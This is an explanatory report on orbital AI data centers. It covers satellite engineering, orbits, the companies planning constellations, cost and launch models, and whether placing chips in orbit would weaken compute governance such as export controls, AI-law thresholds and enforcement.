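# Orbital Data Centers and the Reach of AI Governance

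## What orbital data centers are and which limits they might escape

An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites that carries AI chips, powers them from its own solar panels and exchanges data with users by radio or laser. Like a data center on the ground, it is used either for training, in which many tightly connected chips create an AI model, or for inference, in which a finished model answers requests. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of collecting solar energy in space to a 1941 story by Isaac Asimov, and notes that the hard part has been getting the electricity down to Earth. Computing in orbit avoids that problem because the satellite uses the electricity on board and only has to send down data.

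Agüera y Arcas and colleagues work at Google, which published their design in November 2025. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to one million computing satellites. The FCC approved the request on November 25 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

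The location of AI chips matters because much AI policy depends on who may buy them, how many a developer uses, and which government can inspect them. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by the research group Forethought, is mostly about costs, but it also raises the possibility that AI developers could exploit "jurisdictional ambiguities" once their compute (the processing capacity used to train or run models) is in space. Whether they could depends partly on what orbital data centers are.

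### The parts of a satellite

The most fully described example is AI1, the first satellite of SpaceX's Starmind project. *Starmind*, the project's web page, lists a wingspan of 70 meters, a height of 20 meters and chips that together draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak.

Most of that wingspan is solar array. Quartz (2026) reported panels that yield 250 watts per square meter and 150 kilowatts in total, which implies about 600 square meters of panel. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square meter, so the array would turn a little under a fifth of it into usable power. These figures are still changing. In October 2026, Musk spoke of more than 250 kilowatts and a span of over 75 meters, according to the Russian trade-press report *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026). Musk estimated that this is about 20% more power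 than the International Space Station generates.

The chips take up little of each satellite. Jin describes a payload of one Nvidia rack holding 72 of the company's Rubin graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, although SpaceX says it can fit chips from any maker. A gigawatt of computing, the scale at which AI companies now plan sites on the ground, would take about 8,300 satellites at 120 kilowatts each. A large training run using 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 satellites working as a single machine.

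Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry that heat away, so it can leave only as infrared radiation from a surface. AI1 pumps liquid past the chips and out to a folding radiator, with spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose heat pipes and radiators for the same purpose.

Lasers connect the satellites. The capacity of these links limits which workloads an orbital data center can run, since training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does. Google's engineers estimate that a training-grade link between satellites must carry about 10 terabits per second, while the optical links on sale for spacecraft carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, at least a hundred times less. They propose flying the satellites close together. The light a receiver collects falls with the square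 of the distance, so at short range it collects enough to use the faster transceivers already found in ground data centers.

Finally, the satellites need a connection to the ground. AI1 would send its results by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation, which would relay them to its licensed earth stations. In *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its answer to objectors at the FCC, SpaceX says it will rely "almost entirely" on optical links and keep some radio spectrum for backup commands and tracking. Because the atmosphere interferes with light, Google would use radio for a pilot and lasers later. Either way, the operator needs a ground segment, meaning the antennas, control centers and networks on Earth through which it commands the satellites and customers use them.

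Unlike a data center on the ground, a satellite has no technicians, so a chip that fails in orbit stays broken. Forethought expects operators to accept these losses and launch replacements.

### The orbit

A satellite a few hundred kilometers up can spend about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids nearly all of this shadow. A satellite in this orbit passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening, local time.

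The Earth's bulge at the equator can keep a dawn-dusk orbit facing the Sun. Without the bulge, the plane of the orbit would hold a fixed direction against the stars as the Earth traveled around the Sun, and within three months the satellite would be passing over places where it was noon and midnight instead. The bulge's gravity slowly turns the plane. If the orbit is tilted correctly, between 97 and 100 degrees to the equator for the altitudes in SpaceX's filing, the plane turns about one degree a day, or one full turn a year, and so keeps facing the Sun without using fuel. Satellites at 600 or 700 kilometers still go through a season of short eclipses around one solstice, because the Earth's axis is tilted.

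Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that a solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth. Forethought says three to five times, compared with a panel at a good site on the ground. This orbit also adds delay, because the satellite is often far from a given user.

The representative layout in SpaceX's filing has 998,240 satellites. About half of them, 499,500, would circle at about 30 degrees to the equator. These would pass behind the Earth on every orbit, so they would need batteries or have to leave their chips idle while in shadow. The other half would fly in 44 thin sun-synchronous shells, each a single ring of more than 11,000 satellites, with one every four kilometers.

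### Constellation or station

Early drawings of orbital data centers often showed one enormous structure. In its 2024 white paper, the American startup Starcloud described a five-gigawatt station with solar arrays about four kilometers on a side. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, calculates a similar area for the same power, 15 square kilometers, assuming that the panels turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. A single station is attractive because cables can connect its chips. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that people or robots would have to assemble it in space, that it would have trouble dodging debris, and that holding it together would add mass.

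The companies now filing with regulators, including Starcloud, want constellations of satellites that each arrive complete and work alone or with their neighbors. Google's illustrative design is a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometers, all within one kilometer of the center, with neighbors drifting between roughly 100 and 200 meters apart. SpaceX's satellites would be spaced much farther apart, in rings. Marcy, an astronomer worried about the night sky, cites the filings of SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin but calculates the brightness of a four-kilometer structure. That estimate does not apply to a satellite as small as the 70-meter AI1.

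The choice between a station and a constellation also affects regulation. A station would be one object with one owner and a known capacity. A constellation can grow with every launch, and its chips can change as new satellites replace those that burn up, so regulators applying a rule based on its total computing power would have to keep recalculating that total.

### Who plans what

The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, keeps the most useful list of orbital data center projects. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), which the foundation published in May, lists nine.

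| Operator and project | Country | Planned satellites | Planned orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | US | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km; 30-degree and sun-synchronous |
| Starcloud | US | 88,000 | 600–850 km; dawn-dusk |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | US | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km; sun-synchronous |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | US | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km; dawn-dusk |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body) | China | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km; low inclination and dawn-dusk |
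| Google and Planet (Project Suncatcher) | US | 81 | about 650 km; dawn-dusk |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 | 700–800 km; dawn-dusk |
| TakeMe2Space | India | 6 | low Earth orbit |
| Space Compass | Japan | 3 or more | geostationary |

The sizes are not comparable. Google's 81 comes from a worked example in its paper. The company calls the project a "moonshot", and its actual plans may differ. The four largest numbers are what American companies have asked the FCC to allow, and they have little to lose by asking for a high limit. SpaceX also asked for exemptions from the usual deployment deadlines and from the surety bond that backs them, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). For scale, about 15,000 active satellites of all kinds were in orbit in May 2026.

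Starcloud is the oldest of the specialist startups. Founded as Lumen Orbit in January 2024, it launched its first satellite, carrying one Nvidia data-center chip, in November 2025 and applied for its constellation of 88,000 satellites in February 2026. By August investors valued it at $2.3 billion. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, filed its own application in March 2026 and would route its traffic through TeraWave, a communications constellation that it also has yet to build. Google plans to launch prototypes as early as 2027.

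Nvidia plans to supply these constellations rather than run one, so it is not on the list. In March 2026 it announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a computing platform designed for use in space. The announcement is significant for chip policy because Nvidia already dominates AI hardware on the ground.

China has at least two orbital data center programs under way. The Three-Body Computing Constellation has had 12 satellites in orbit since May 2025, and its operators have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on board. Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology plans only 16 satellites but reportedly has $8.4 billion in credit lines, which suggests larger ambitions. Marcy also cites a five-year plan for space data centers from the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the main state contractor. In NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026),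 analysts at the University of Virginia describe Three-Body as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy, and argue that the United States should judge orbital computing by its security value as well as its price. The operators of such a program might want to escape American rules, but they are not trying to escape their own government.

SpaceX is in a unique position because it launches its own rockets and, since merging with Musk's AI company xAI on February 2, 2026, also develops AI. The merger came three days after SpaceX's FCC filing and created a business worth $1.25 trillion, according to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, at a price that valued the company at just under $1.8 trillion. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) reports that by late June, Anthropic had expressed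 interest in orbital computing through a partnership with SpaceX, and Google, an early investor in SpaceX, was in talks with it about developing orbital data centers. An AI laboratory could therefore end up running its models on satellites that a direct competitor owns and launches.

SpaceX promises on its web page to launch thousands of AI satellites from as soon as late 2027. But Shi and Christensen point out that in the prospectus it filed before the share sale, the company warned investors of unproven technology, doubtful commercial viability and possible delays to Starship, the large rocket on which the plan depends. Tokos suspects that talk of orbital data centers serves partly to justify a high share price. That may be so, but a company with that motive could still build them. Starcloud's satellite and the twelve Chinese ones already exist, though they are tiny compared with the projects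 described in the filings.

### Why compute looked governable

The fear that AI developers could escape government control by moving to orbit assumes that governments have some control over them now. The standard account of that control is *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, published in February 2024 by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. It defines compute governance as steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to computing power, which it compares with the data, algorithms and skilled people that also go into a model. Chips differ in four ways from inputs such as algorithms, which anyone can copy without leaving a trace.

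- They are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in one place, with a large supply of electricity and a lot of waste heat.
- They are excludable. A chip is a physical object, and a seller or a state can keep it from someone.
- They are quantifiable. A regulator can count chips, or the arithmetic operations in a training run, and write a threshold into a rule.
- Few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

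Sastry and colleagues warned that careless compute rules could invade privacy and entrench the powerful. They also warned that compute rules have limits, because better algorithms and chips would let developers reach a given capability with less hardware.

Governments have since taken up the idea unevenly. A US executive order of October 2023 had already required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26. The US has kept its export controls on advanced chips, although in May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a plan to cap chip exports country by country. As the paper warned, developers now get more from each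 unit of training compute and spend much more compute on inference, letting a finished model reason at length before it answers. The size of a training run is therefore less informative to regulators than it was in 2024.

That shift matters for orbital data centers because Forethought expects low bandwidth between satellites to limit the satellites to inference, at least at first. A rule that counts only training operations would miss most of the early satellites' work, but it would also miss inference in data centers on the ground.

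Launching a chip does not obviously make it less governable on the four counts. The same few companies manufacture it. Someone has to deliver it to a launch site, and Forethought regards SpaceX's Starship as the only near-term route to orbit at scale, which narrows the supply chain further. The area of a satellite's solar panels limits how much power its chips can draw. Detection is less clear-cut. A constellation of satellites with 70-meter wings is hard to hide, but observers can't tell from its orbit which model it runs or for whom, and Marcy notes that many military satellites fly in secret and remain uncatalogued. A government clearly loses the option of sending an inspector.

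### What escape could mean

In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma, a specialist in data privacy and cyber law, warns that orbital servers will be "Legal Ghost Ships", permanently offshore and "beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena". Developers give other reasons for moving to orbit. SpaceX calls satellites the fastest way to add computing "given the growing difficulty of finding electrical power sources on Earth", and Google's team writes about energy, land and water. A company is unlikely to announce that it is fleeing regulation, so these stated motives prove little about effects. They do suggest that "escape" covers several things, and an operator might achieve one but not the rest.

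**Energy and local permitting.** Developers openly advertise orbit as a way around these limits. New data centers on Earth wait years for a grid connection, and neighbors object to their use of power and water. SpaceX counts the absence of zoning permits among Starmind's advantages, according to the technology news site Notebookcheck. The company also told the FCC in March 2026 that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, does not apply to operations that take place solely in space. Orbital operators avoid county planning boards but must deal with other regulators, chiefly the FCC for radio frequencies and the Federal Aviation Administration for launches. Whether moving to orbit is worthwhile depends mostly on launch cost, the price of putting a kilogram into orbit.

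**Export controls.** The United States restricts who may obtain its most advanced chips, especially in China. Orbital data centers could weaken those controls in two separate ways. A company might put restricted chips on a satellite that a foreign firm owns or controls. The issue would then be whether launching or transferring the satellite counts as an export. Or a customer in a restricted country might use chips on an American-controlled satellite over a network. Such remote access is already a problem for export controls when the chips are in an ordinary cloud data center. Controls on American chips also don't stop China from equipping its own constellations with chips it makes itself.

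**AI law.** Statutes such as the EU's AI Act and SB 53 put duties on those who develop models or offer them to the public. Moving the chips could matter a great deal for duties that depend on where the computing happens, but it doesn't affect duties tied to the company or the customer. Sharma's argument is less sweeping than the image of ghost ships suggests. He accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction over an American satellite and that European or Indian privacy law still covers the data of people in those places. The problem, on this account, is that laws overlap and there is no agreement on whose regulator may act. A more thorough escape would need a flag of convenience, meaning registration in a state chosen for its light rules. This is plausible, since SpaceX, in the same reply to its critics, refers to satellite operators "that choose to license overseas".

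**Practical enforcement.** A law can apply in full and still be hard to enforce. Sharma's strongest point is that no regulator can board a satellite to audit it, and no court can have its servers seized. How much that matters depends on how often enforcement requires physical access to the hardware. SpaceX's headquarters, launch sites, shareholders and staff are all within reach of American courts, and the answers its satellites produce are useless until they arrive at an antenna on the ground. Enforcement would be much harder against an operator whose owners, control center and customers were all in a state unwilling to cooperate. But it would be nearly as hard if the operator's chips were in a warehouse in that state, so it is often more useful to compare an orbital data center with that warehouse.

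## What physics and cost models say about escaping the energy limit

Electricity is the limit that developers most openly hope to escape by moving to orbit. American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and are projected to use between 325 and 580 in 2028. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory study, Turyshev (2026) calculates that the country would have to add between 3.4 and 9.2 gigawatts of steady supply each year to keep up, and add it where the data centers are.

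Data center developers are limited more by the wait for power than by a shortage of energy. A grid connection can take five years in many parts of the United States, but a developer can build its own power plant instead. xAI opened its Memphis data center in 122 days with on-site gas turbines. Forethought therefore compares orbit with off-grid power as well as with the grid. Off-grid power costs more than grid power, and turbine makers have backlogs of several years, so an alternative could compete. Orbit's ability to compete depends mainly on how many kilograms of satellite each kilowatt of chips needs and how much each kilogram costs to build and launch.

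### Powering and cooling one megawatt

Satellites whose chips draw one megawatt in total, or about eight of SpaceX's AI1 satellites, would need about 3,700 square meters of solar cells if the satellites were always in sunlight and the cells never aged. Sunlight in orbit provides 1,361 watts per square meter, and cells that convert 20% of it produce 272 watts per square meter.

Forethought allows for two losses. It assumes that an array in a dawn-dusk orbit delivers 95% of its full output over time, and that cheap silicon cells lose 8% of their power each year. After five years they produce 0.92⁵, or 66%, of what they did when new. To have a full megawatt left at that point, the operator has to launch a larger array:

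1,000,000 ÷ (1,361 × 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.92⁵) ≈ 5,870 square meters

Gaps between the cells, wiring losses and heat lower the output of panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites by another 28%. That raises the required panel area to about 8,100 square meters, slightly more than a soccer field.

The solar cells used on traditional space missions degrade by only about 0.2% a year, but they cost $50 to $100 per watt, compared with $0.20 to $0.50 for silicon. Because newer chips make old ones uneconomic after about five years, Forethought sees no point in paying for panels that would outlast them.

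The radiator comes next. According to the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface sheds εσT⁴ watts per square meter as infrared light. T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε, the emissivity, measures how close the surface comes to a perfect radiator. A flat panel radiates from both faces. It also absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth and the Earth's own heat, which Forethought subtracts:

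net heat shed = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(0.3S + σTₑ⁴)

Here α is the fraction of sunlight that white paint absorbs, 9%, and S is the intensity of sunlight, taken here as 1,366 watts per square meter. F is the fraction of the panel's view that the Earth fills, one quarter, 0.3 is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects, and Tₑ is the Earth's effective temperature, 253 kelvins. With an emissivity of 0.92, each square meter of panel at 20°C emits 770 watts and absorbs 137, for a net loss of 633. At 40°C the net loss is 866 watts. A megawatt of heat therefore needs about 1,580 square meters of panel at 20°C, or 1,155 at 40°C.

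This formula has a small error. It multiplies the Earth's heat by α, but paint that reflects sunlight still absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it, so the multiplier should be ε, as in Turyshev's version. The corrected figures are about 585 and 818 watts, which makes the radiator 6 to 8% larger but still less than a third the size of the solar array.

Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, a hotter radiator can be much smaller. Modellers disagree about how hot it can run. van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, uses 370 kelvins, or 97°C, based on a remark by Musk about what AI chips tolerate. Forethought says that modern chips slow down at 83 to 85°C and that the coolant has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, so it puts the practical maximum at 40 to 60°C. Turyshev assumes 77°C and concedes that this leaves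 little margin. His radiator is still larger, at 2,500 square meters, because he counts only one radiating face, adds 25% to the load for pumps and power conversion, and assumes the surface absorbs more heat from its surroundings.

The choice of radiator matters most for weight. Those on the International Space Station, a 1990s design that runs at about −40°C, shed 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so a megawatt would take 77 metric tons of them. Forethought's carbon-fiber panels would shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram and weigh three to six tons for the same megawatt. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite radiators imply about 90 watts per kilogram, but nobody has flown panels as good as Forethought's at this scale. If such panels proved impossible, using the station's design would still be physically possible, but at a launch cost of $250 per kilogram it would add more than $8 billion per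 gigawatt, by Forethought's estimate.

### Kilograms per kilowatt

In one of Forethought's forecasts, 1,095 Starship launches put about four gigawatts of computing into orbit. At 150 tons per launch, that is 41 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt of chips. Turyshev adds up the parts and gets a similar result, 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. He allows 17 kilograms for the solar array, 12.5 for the radiator, and between 5 and 30 for structure, thrusters, shielding, chip housings and the rest.

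Musk has spoken of satellites that produce 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX's newest internet satellite, Starlink V3, weighs about two tons and carries no rack of AI chips. Forethought calculates that its 257 square meters of solar panel yield 50 kilowatts. That is 40 kilograms per kilowatt, four times Musk's figure. Van Berkel estimates 100 kilowatts for the same satellite, but only by assuming 30% efficient solar cells.

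Two academic designs would match or beat that figure. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) describe panels, each 1.7 meters square, that combine solar cells on the front, a one-kilowatt computing module in the middle and a vapor chamber on the back. The vapor chamber is a flat, sealed vessel in which water evaporates near the chips and condenses elsewhere, spreading the heat over the whole surface. It also supports the solar cells, so they need no separate frame. Because the heat is spread over a large area, the chips could run at about 40°C, and the designers estimate that they would then use a quarter less energy per token, or word fragment, than with coolant at 60°C. A satellite of 16,000 panels, 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long, would deliver 16 megawatts and fit into a single 150-ton Starship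 load. Almost every component would have to be custom-made, however.

In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose stringing thousands of two-kilowatt nodes along a vertical tether kilometers long. The Earth pulls harder on the lower end while orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, which keeps the tether taut without heavy trusses. Each node weighs 10 kilograms, of which the radiator takes five and the solar panels two. That leaves three kilograms, which looks like very little for the processors, the optical equipment, the tether and a two-centimeter-thick shield of water and aluminum.

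The effect on the launch bill is direct:

| Source of the estimate | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launching 1 GW at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Bargatin and colleagues | 5 | $1.0 billion |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 9.4 | $1.9 billion |
| Musk | 10 | $2.0 billion |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, using Starlink v2 mini | about 20 | $4.1 billion |
| Forethought, implied | about 41 | $8.2 billion |
| Turyshev | 34–59 | $6.8–11.8 billion |

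Van Berkel concludes that launch costs are modest, at $2 billion per gigawatt, because he accepts Musk's mass estimate. With Forethought's estimate, the same calculation gives a cost four times as high.

### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought estimated the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing for three cases on Earth and three in orbit. The last column gives the total cost excluding chips, which cost $25.6 billion in every case.

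| Scenario | Main assumptions | Total | Without chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid | Grid power, ordinary cooling | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Earth, off-grid, conservative | Solar panels with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Earth, off-grid, optimistic | Solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, conservative | Launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
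| Orbit, median | Launch at $100 per kg, mass 17% lower | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | Launch at $50 per kg, mass 54% lower | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

When launch costs $100 per kilogram, a data center in orbit costs about the same as one on Earth. Orbit is $1.8 billion, or 5%, cheaper than the cheapest site on Earth, but that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in several of the inputs. From one orbital scenario to the next, the satellites get lighter as well as cheaper to launch. If launch prices fell to $50 per kilogram but servers didn't get lighter, the saving would be smaller than the table shows.

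In its model, Forethought spreads the cost of a site on Earth over 20 years, since new chips can go into the old building, but writes off the panels and radiators in orbit after five. The shorter period raises the estimated annual cost of an orbital data center, but it is justified because nobody can reuse a satellite's solar array once its chips are obsolete.

If only the cost of electricity matters, orbit becomes competitive much sooner. Forethought estimates that a Starlink-type array able to supply one kilowatt continuously weighs 17.56 kilograms and costs $1,198 to make. Solar power with gas backup on Earth costs $5,590 per kilowatt. Orbit matches that cost when launch costs (5,590 − 1,198) ÷ 17.56, or $250 per kilogram. An off-grid site that relies on batteries alone costs $20,307 per kilowatt, mostly for the batteries, and orbit would match it at nearly $1,100 per kilogram. A developer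 who can get gas turbines therefore has much less reason to build in orbit than one who can't.

Cheap electricity would save relatively little. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $35 to $60 billion to build and about $0.6 billion a year to power, so even free electricity would save only $3 billion over five years. The larger potential benefits of orbit are avoiding electrical equipment, which accounts for $14 to $18 billion of van Berkel's construction cost, and being available when the grid is not.

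### Dead chips and aging panels

Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything in orbit except the chips to allow for chips that fail, and this allowance is worth rechecking. It assumes that about 9% of chips fail each year, so 0.91⁵, or 62%, still work after five years and 38% have failed. The 9% rate comes from Meta, which recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a training cluster of 16,384 chips. All 419 would come to 17% a year, so the 9% must exclude some of them.

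That is too much if the aim is to deliver a given amount of computing over five years. The 38% are dead only on the last day, and until each one fails it does useful work. The average share of chips out of action over the whole period is

1 − (1 − 0.91⁵) ÷ (−5 ln 0.91) ≈ 20%

An operator has to launch about 25% more hardware to make up for an average loss of 20%. Turyshev's formula for the lifetime penalty, λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT)), gives the same figure when λ is the failure rate and T is five years. In Forethought's median scenario, this correction would save a little under $1 billion per gigawatt. But an operator that had promised customers a full gigawatt on the last day would need to start with 60% more hardware.

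Forethought also enlarges the solar array by half so that aging cells can still power every chip in year five. But it assumes that the cells lose 8% of their output each year and that 9% of the chips fail, so by then more than a third of the chips would no longer need power. An array with no allowance for aging would always be large enough for the working chips. Forethought expects "modest savings" from this overlap, but the array could be a third smaller, saving about 2,700 square meters and six tons per megawatt. SpaceX may also be counting on chips failing as the array ages. If AI1's original 150-kilowatt array lost 8% of its output a year, it would drop below the chips' average draw of 120 kilowatts before the end of the third year.

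Both corrections favor orbit, although the failure rate is a guess. A satellite has no dust or humidity inside, but it has to survive launch vibration and then radiation, which chips have tolerated well in ground tests. One broken pump could also disable all of its chips at once. Turyshev calculates that raising the satellite loss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 a year would increase the penalty from 1.27 to 1.58. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would require operating many satellites for a few years.

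Turyshev adds a penalty for obsolescence. If chips on the ground improve by 20% a year while those in orbit stay the same, the combined penalty reaches 1.93. Not all of this penalty should be attributed to orbit, because chips in ordinary data centers age just as fast. Orbit is at a disadvantage because a ground operator can install new chips and keep using the old power supply. Forethought already accounts for this by writing off its satellites after five years.

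### What the other estimates include

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues get an encouraging result from a narrower comparison, between the cost of launch alone and the cost of electricity on Earth. They took Starlink's v2 mini satellite, which weighs 575 kilograms and generates an estimated 28 kilowatts, and spread its launch cost over five years. At $200 per kilogram, this comes to about $810 per kilowatt per year, roughly comparable to the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers spend on electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and they say it is not a full economic analysis. With Forethought's heavier satellite, launch alone would cost about $1,640 per kilowatt per year, still within that range.

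Turyshev divides the cost of a ground facility without its chips, $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, by a satellite mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt. This gives an orbital operator $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to spend on both building and launching a satellite. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers that allowance by $25 per kilogram. By this estimate, a launch price of $250 per kilogram leaves no money for the satellite at the lower end of the range.

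Whether satellites can be built for $150 per kilogram, the amount left after a $100 launch, depends partly on the price of solar panels. Forethought assumes $0.75 per watt for a finished Starlink-type array, which works out to $68 per kilogram and would leave room for more expensive parts. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Starlink's silicon panels cost $10 to $30 per watt now and will cost $5 to $20 in the future, though they warn that their numbers are very rough. At $5 per watt, the array for a gigawatt would cost about $8 billion instead of $1.2 billion, which would push Forethought's median scenario well above the price of a grid-connected site. The disagreement over panel prices is more than tenfold and matters as much as the one over launch prices.

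Starcloud's 2024 white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, promises cheap solar power, cheaper cooling and almost unlimited growth. It describes computing modules of about 40 megawatts each, docked to a central spine. Forethought found the company's cost estimates too optimistic, but acknowledges that Starcloud may have engineering tricks that Forethought's model doesn't include. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, one module with its share of panels and radiators would weigh about 1,600 tons, or eleven Starship loads.

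### What a Starship launch costs

Starship has two stages, a booster and an upper stage called the Ship, which carries the cargo to orbit. Forethought assumes that the booster costs $60 million to build and the Ship $30 million. Its estimate of the launch cost depends on how many flights each stage survives.

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per flight | Cargo | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
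| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tons | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | 150 tons | $32 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tons | $19 |

A rocket carries less cargo when more of its stages are reused, because each reused stage needs fuel to land. Reusing only the booster brings SpaceX's launch cost to $228 per kilogram. Each Ship has to fly about ten times before orbital data centers match the cost of those on Earth. Beyond that, savings depend increasingly on preparing vehicles quickly and cheaply between flights. Forethought expects the cost of this preparation to fall from $5 million to $2 million. If it stayed at $5 million, a hundred flights per vehicle would bring the launch cost down to $39 per kilogram, twice the figure in the table. Fuel and ground operations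 keep the launch cost from falling below about $13 per kilogram.

Ten to 25 flights is a reasonable hope for the booster. SpaceX has reused one of its Falcon boosters 33 times, and about 15 is typical. The Ship is harder to reuse because it reenters from orbital speed, which heats its underside to more than 1,400°C. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem".

Google's estimates also start at about $460 per kilogram with no reuse, and fall to $60 with ten flights and $15 with a hundred. These are SpaceX's own costs, and its customers would pay more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider profit margins as high as 75%, which would turn a cost of $60 into a price just under $250. SpaceX could then run its own orbital data centers at a profit while a startup that bought launches from it lost money on the same design.

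The same paper also projects prices from SpaceX's record, in which the price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass launched has doubled. The projection starts from $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tons launched, when Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's largest rocket before Starship, entered service. Reaching $200 would take almost ten more doublings, to a total of about 370,000 tons, or roughly 180 Starship launches a year until 2035. Reaching $300 would take about 70% less mass. This path is slower than Forethought's, and it assumes that a pattern from one family of rockets carries over to a very different vehicle.

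Launches in 2026 still cost far more than any of these targets. Forethought puts the going rate at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, and Turyshev's benchmark for a dedicated flight on SpaceX's Falcon 9 is about $3,400 per kilogram. Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, after 13 suborbital flights. Foust (2026), in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, reports that one of the Ship's six engines shut down during the ascent and that SpaceX announced the flight would stay suborbital before controllers reconsidered. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, reports that the Ship completed nearly two orbits and released working Starlink satellites. The booster lost one of its 33 engines and came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

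This flight showed that Starship can deliver cargo to orbit, but Wall (2026), in *Starship just reached orbit for the 1st time*, notes that it still has important milestones to meet. The one that matters for orbital data centers is reuse of the Ship. When Forethought wrote its study, SpaceX had caught boosters and reflown one, but had not caught or reflown a Ship. A model can calculate a price per kilogram by assuming ten flights per Ship, but only actual flights will show whether a heat shield lasts that long without costly repairs.

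### Why orbit suits inference better than training

All these comparisons assume that a kilowatt in orbit does as much computing as a kilowatt on the ground, which is probably not true for training. Van Berkel compared training a trillion-parameter model in a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with training it on 8,000 satellites, each about as powerful as one rack.

During training, each rack holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text to calculate how the model's parameters should change. All the racks must then average their results before the next step. Van Berkel measures the network's capacity for this by how much data can cross an imaginary cut through its middle each second. A ground data center, where switches connect every rack to every other, can carry 28,800 terabytes per second across the cut. Satellites would use lasers to reach their immediate neighbors.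 With links as fast as Starlink's, 100 gigabits per second, a flat grid of satellites could carry 2.25 terabytes per second and a 20 by 20 by 20 cube could carry 10.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and the averaging moves about 12 bytes per parameter. If the racks process a million tokens between averages, they perform 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses the cut. The cube of satellites can therefore sustain 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The ground data center, which has enough bandwidth, runs at 2 × 10²¹, or 400 times faster. The flat grid is slower still. Van Berkel calls the model crude and roughly estimates that training costs would rise a hundredfold or more.

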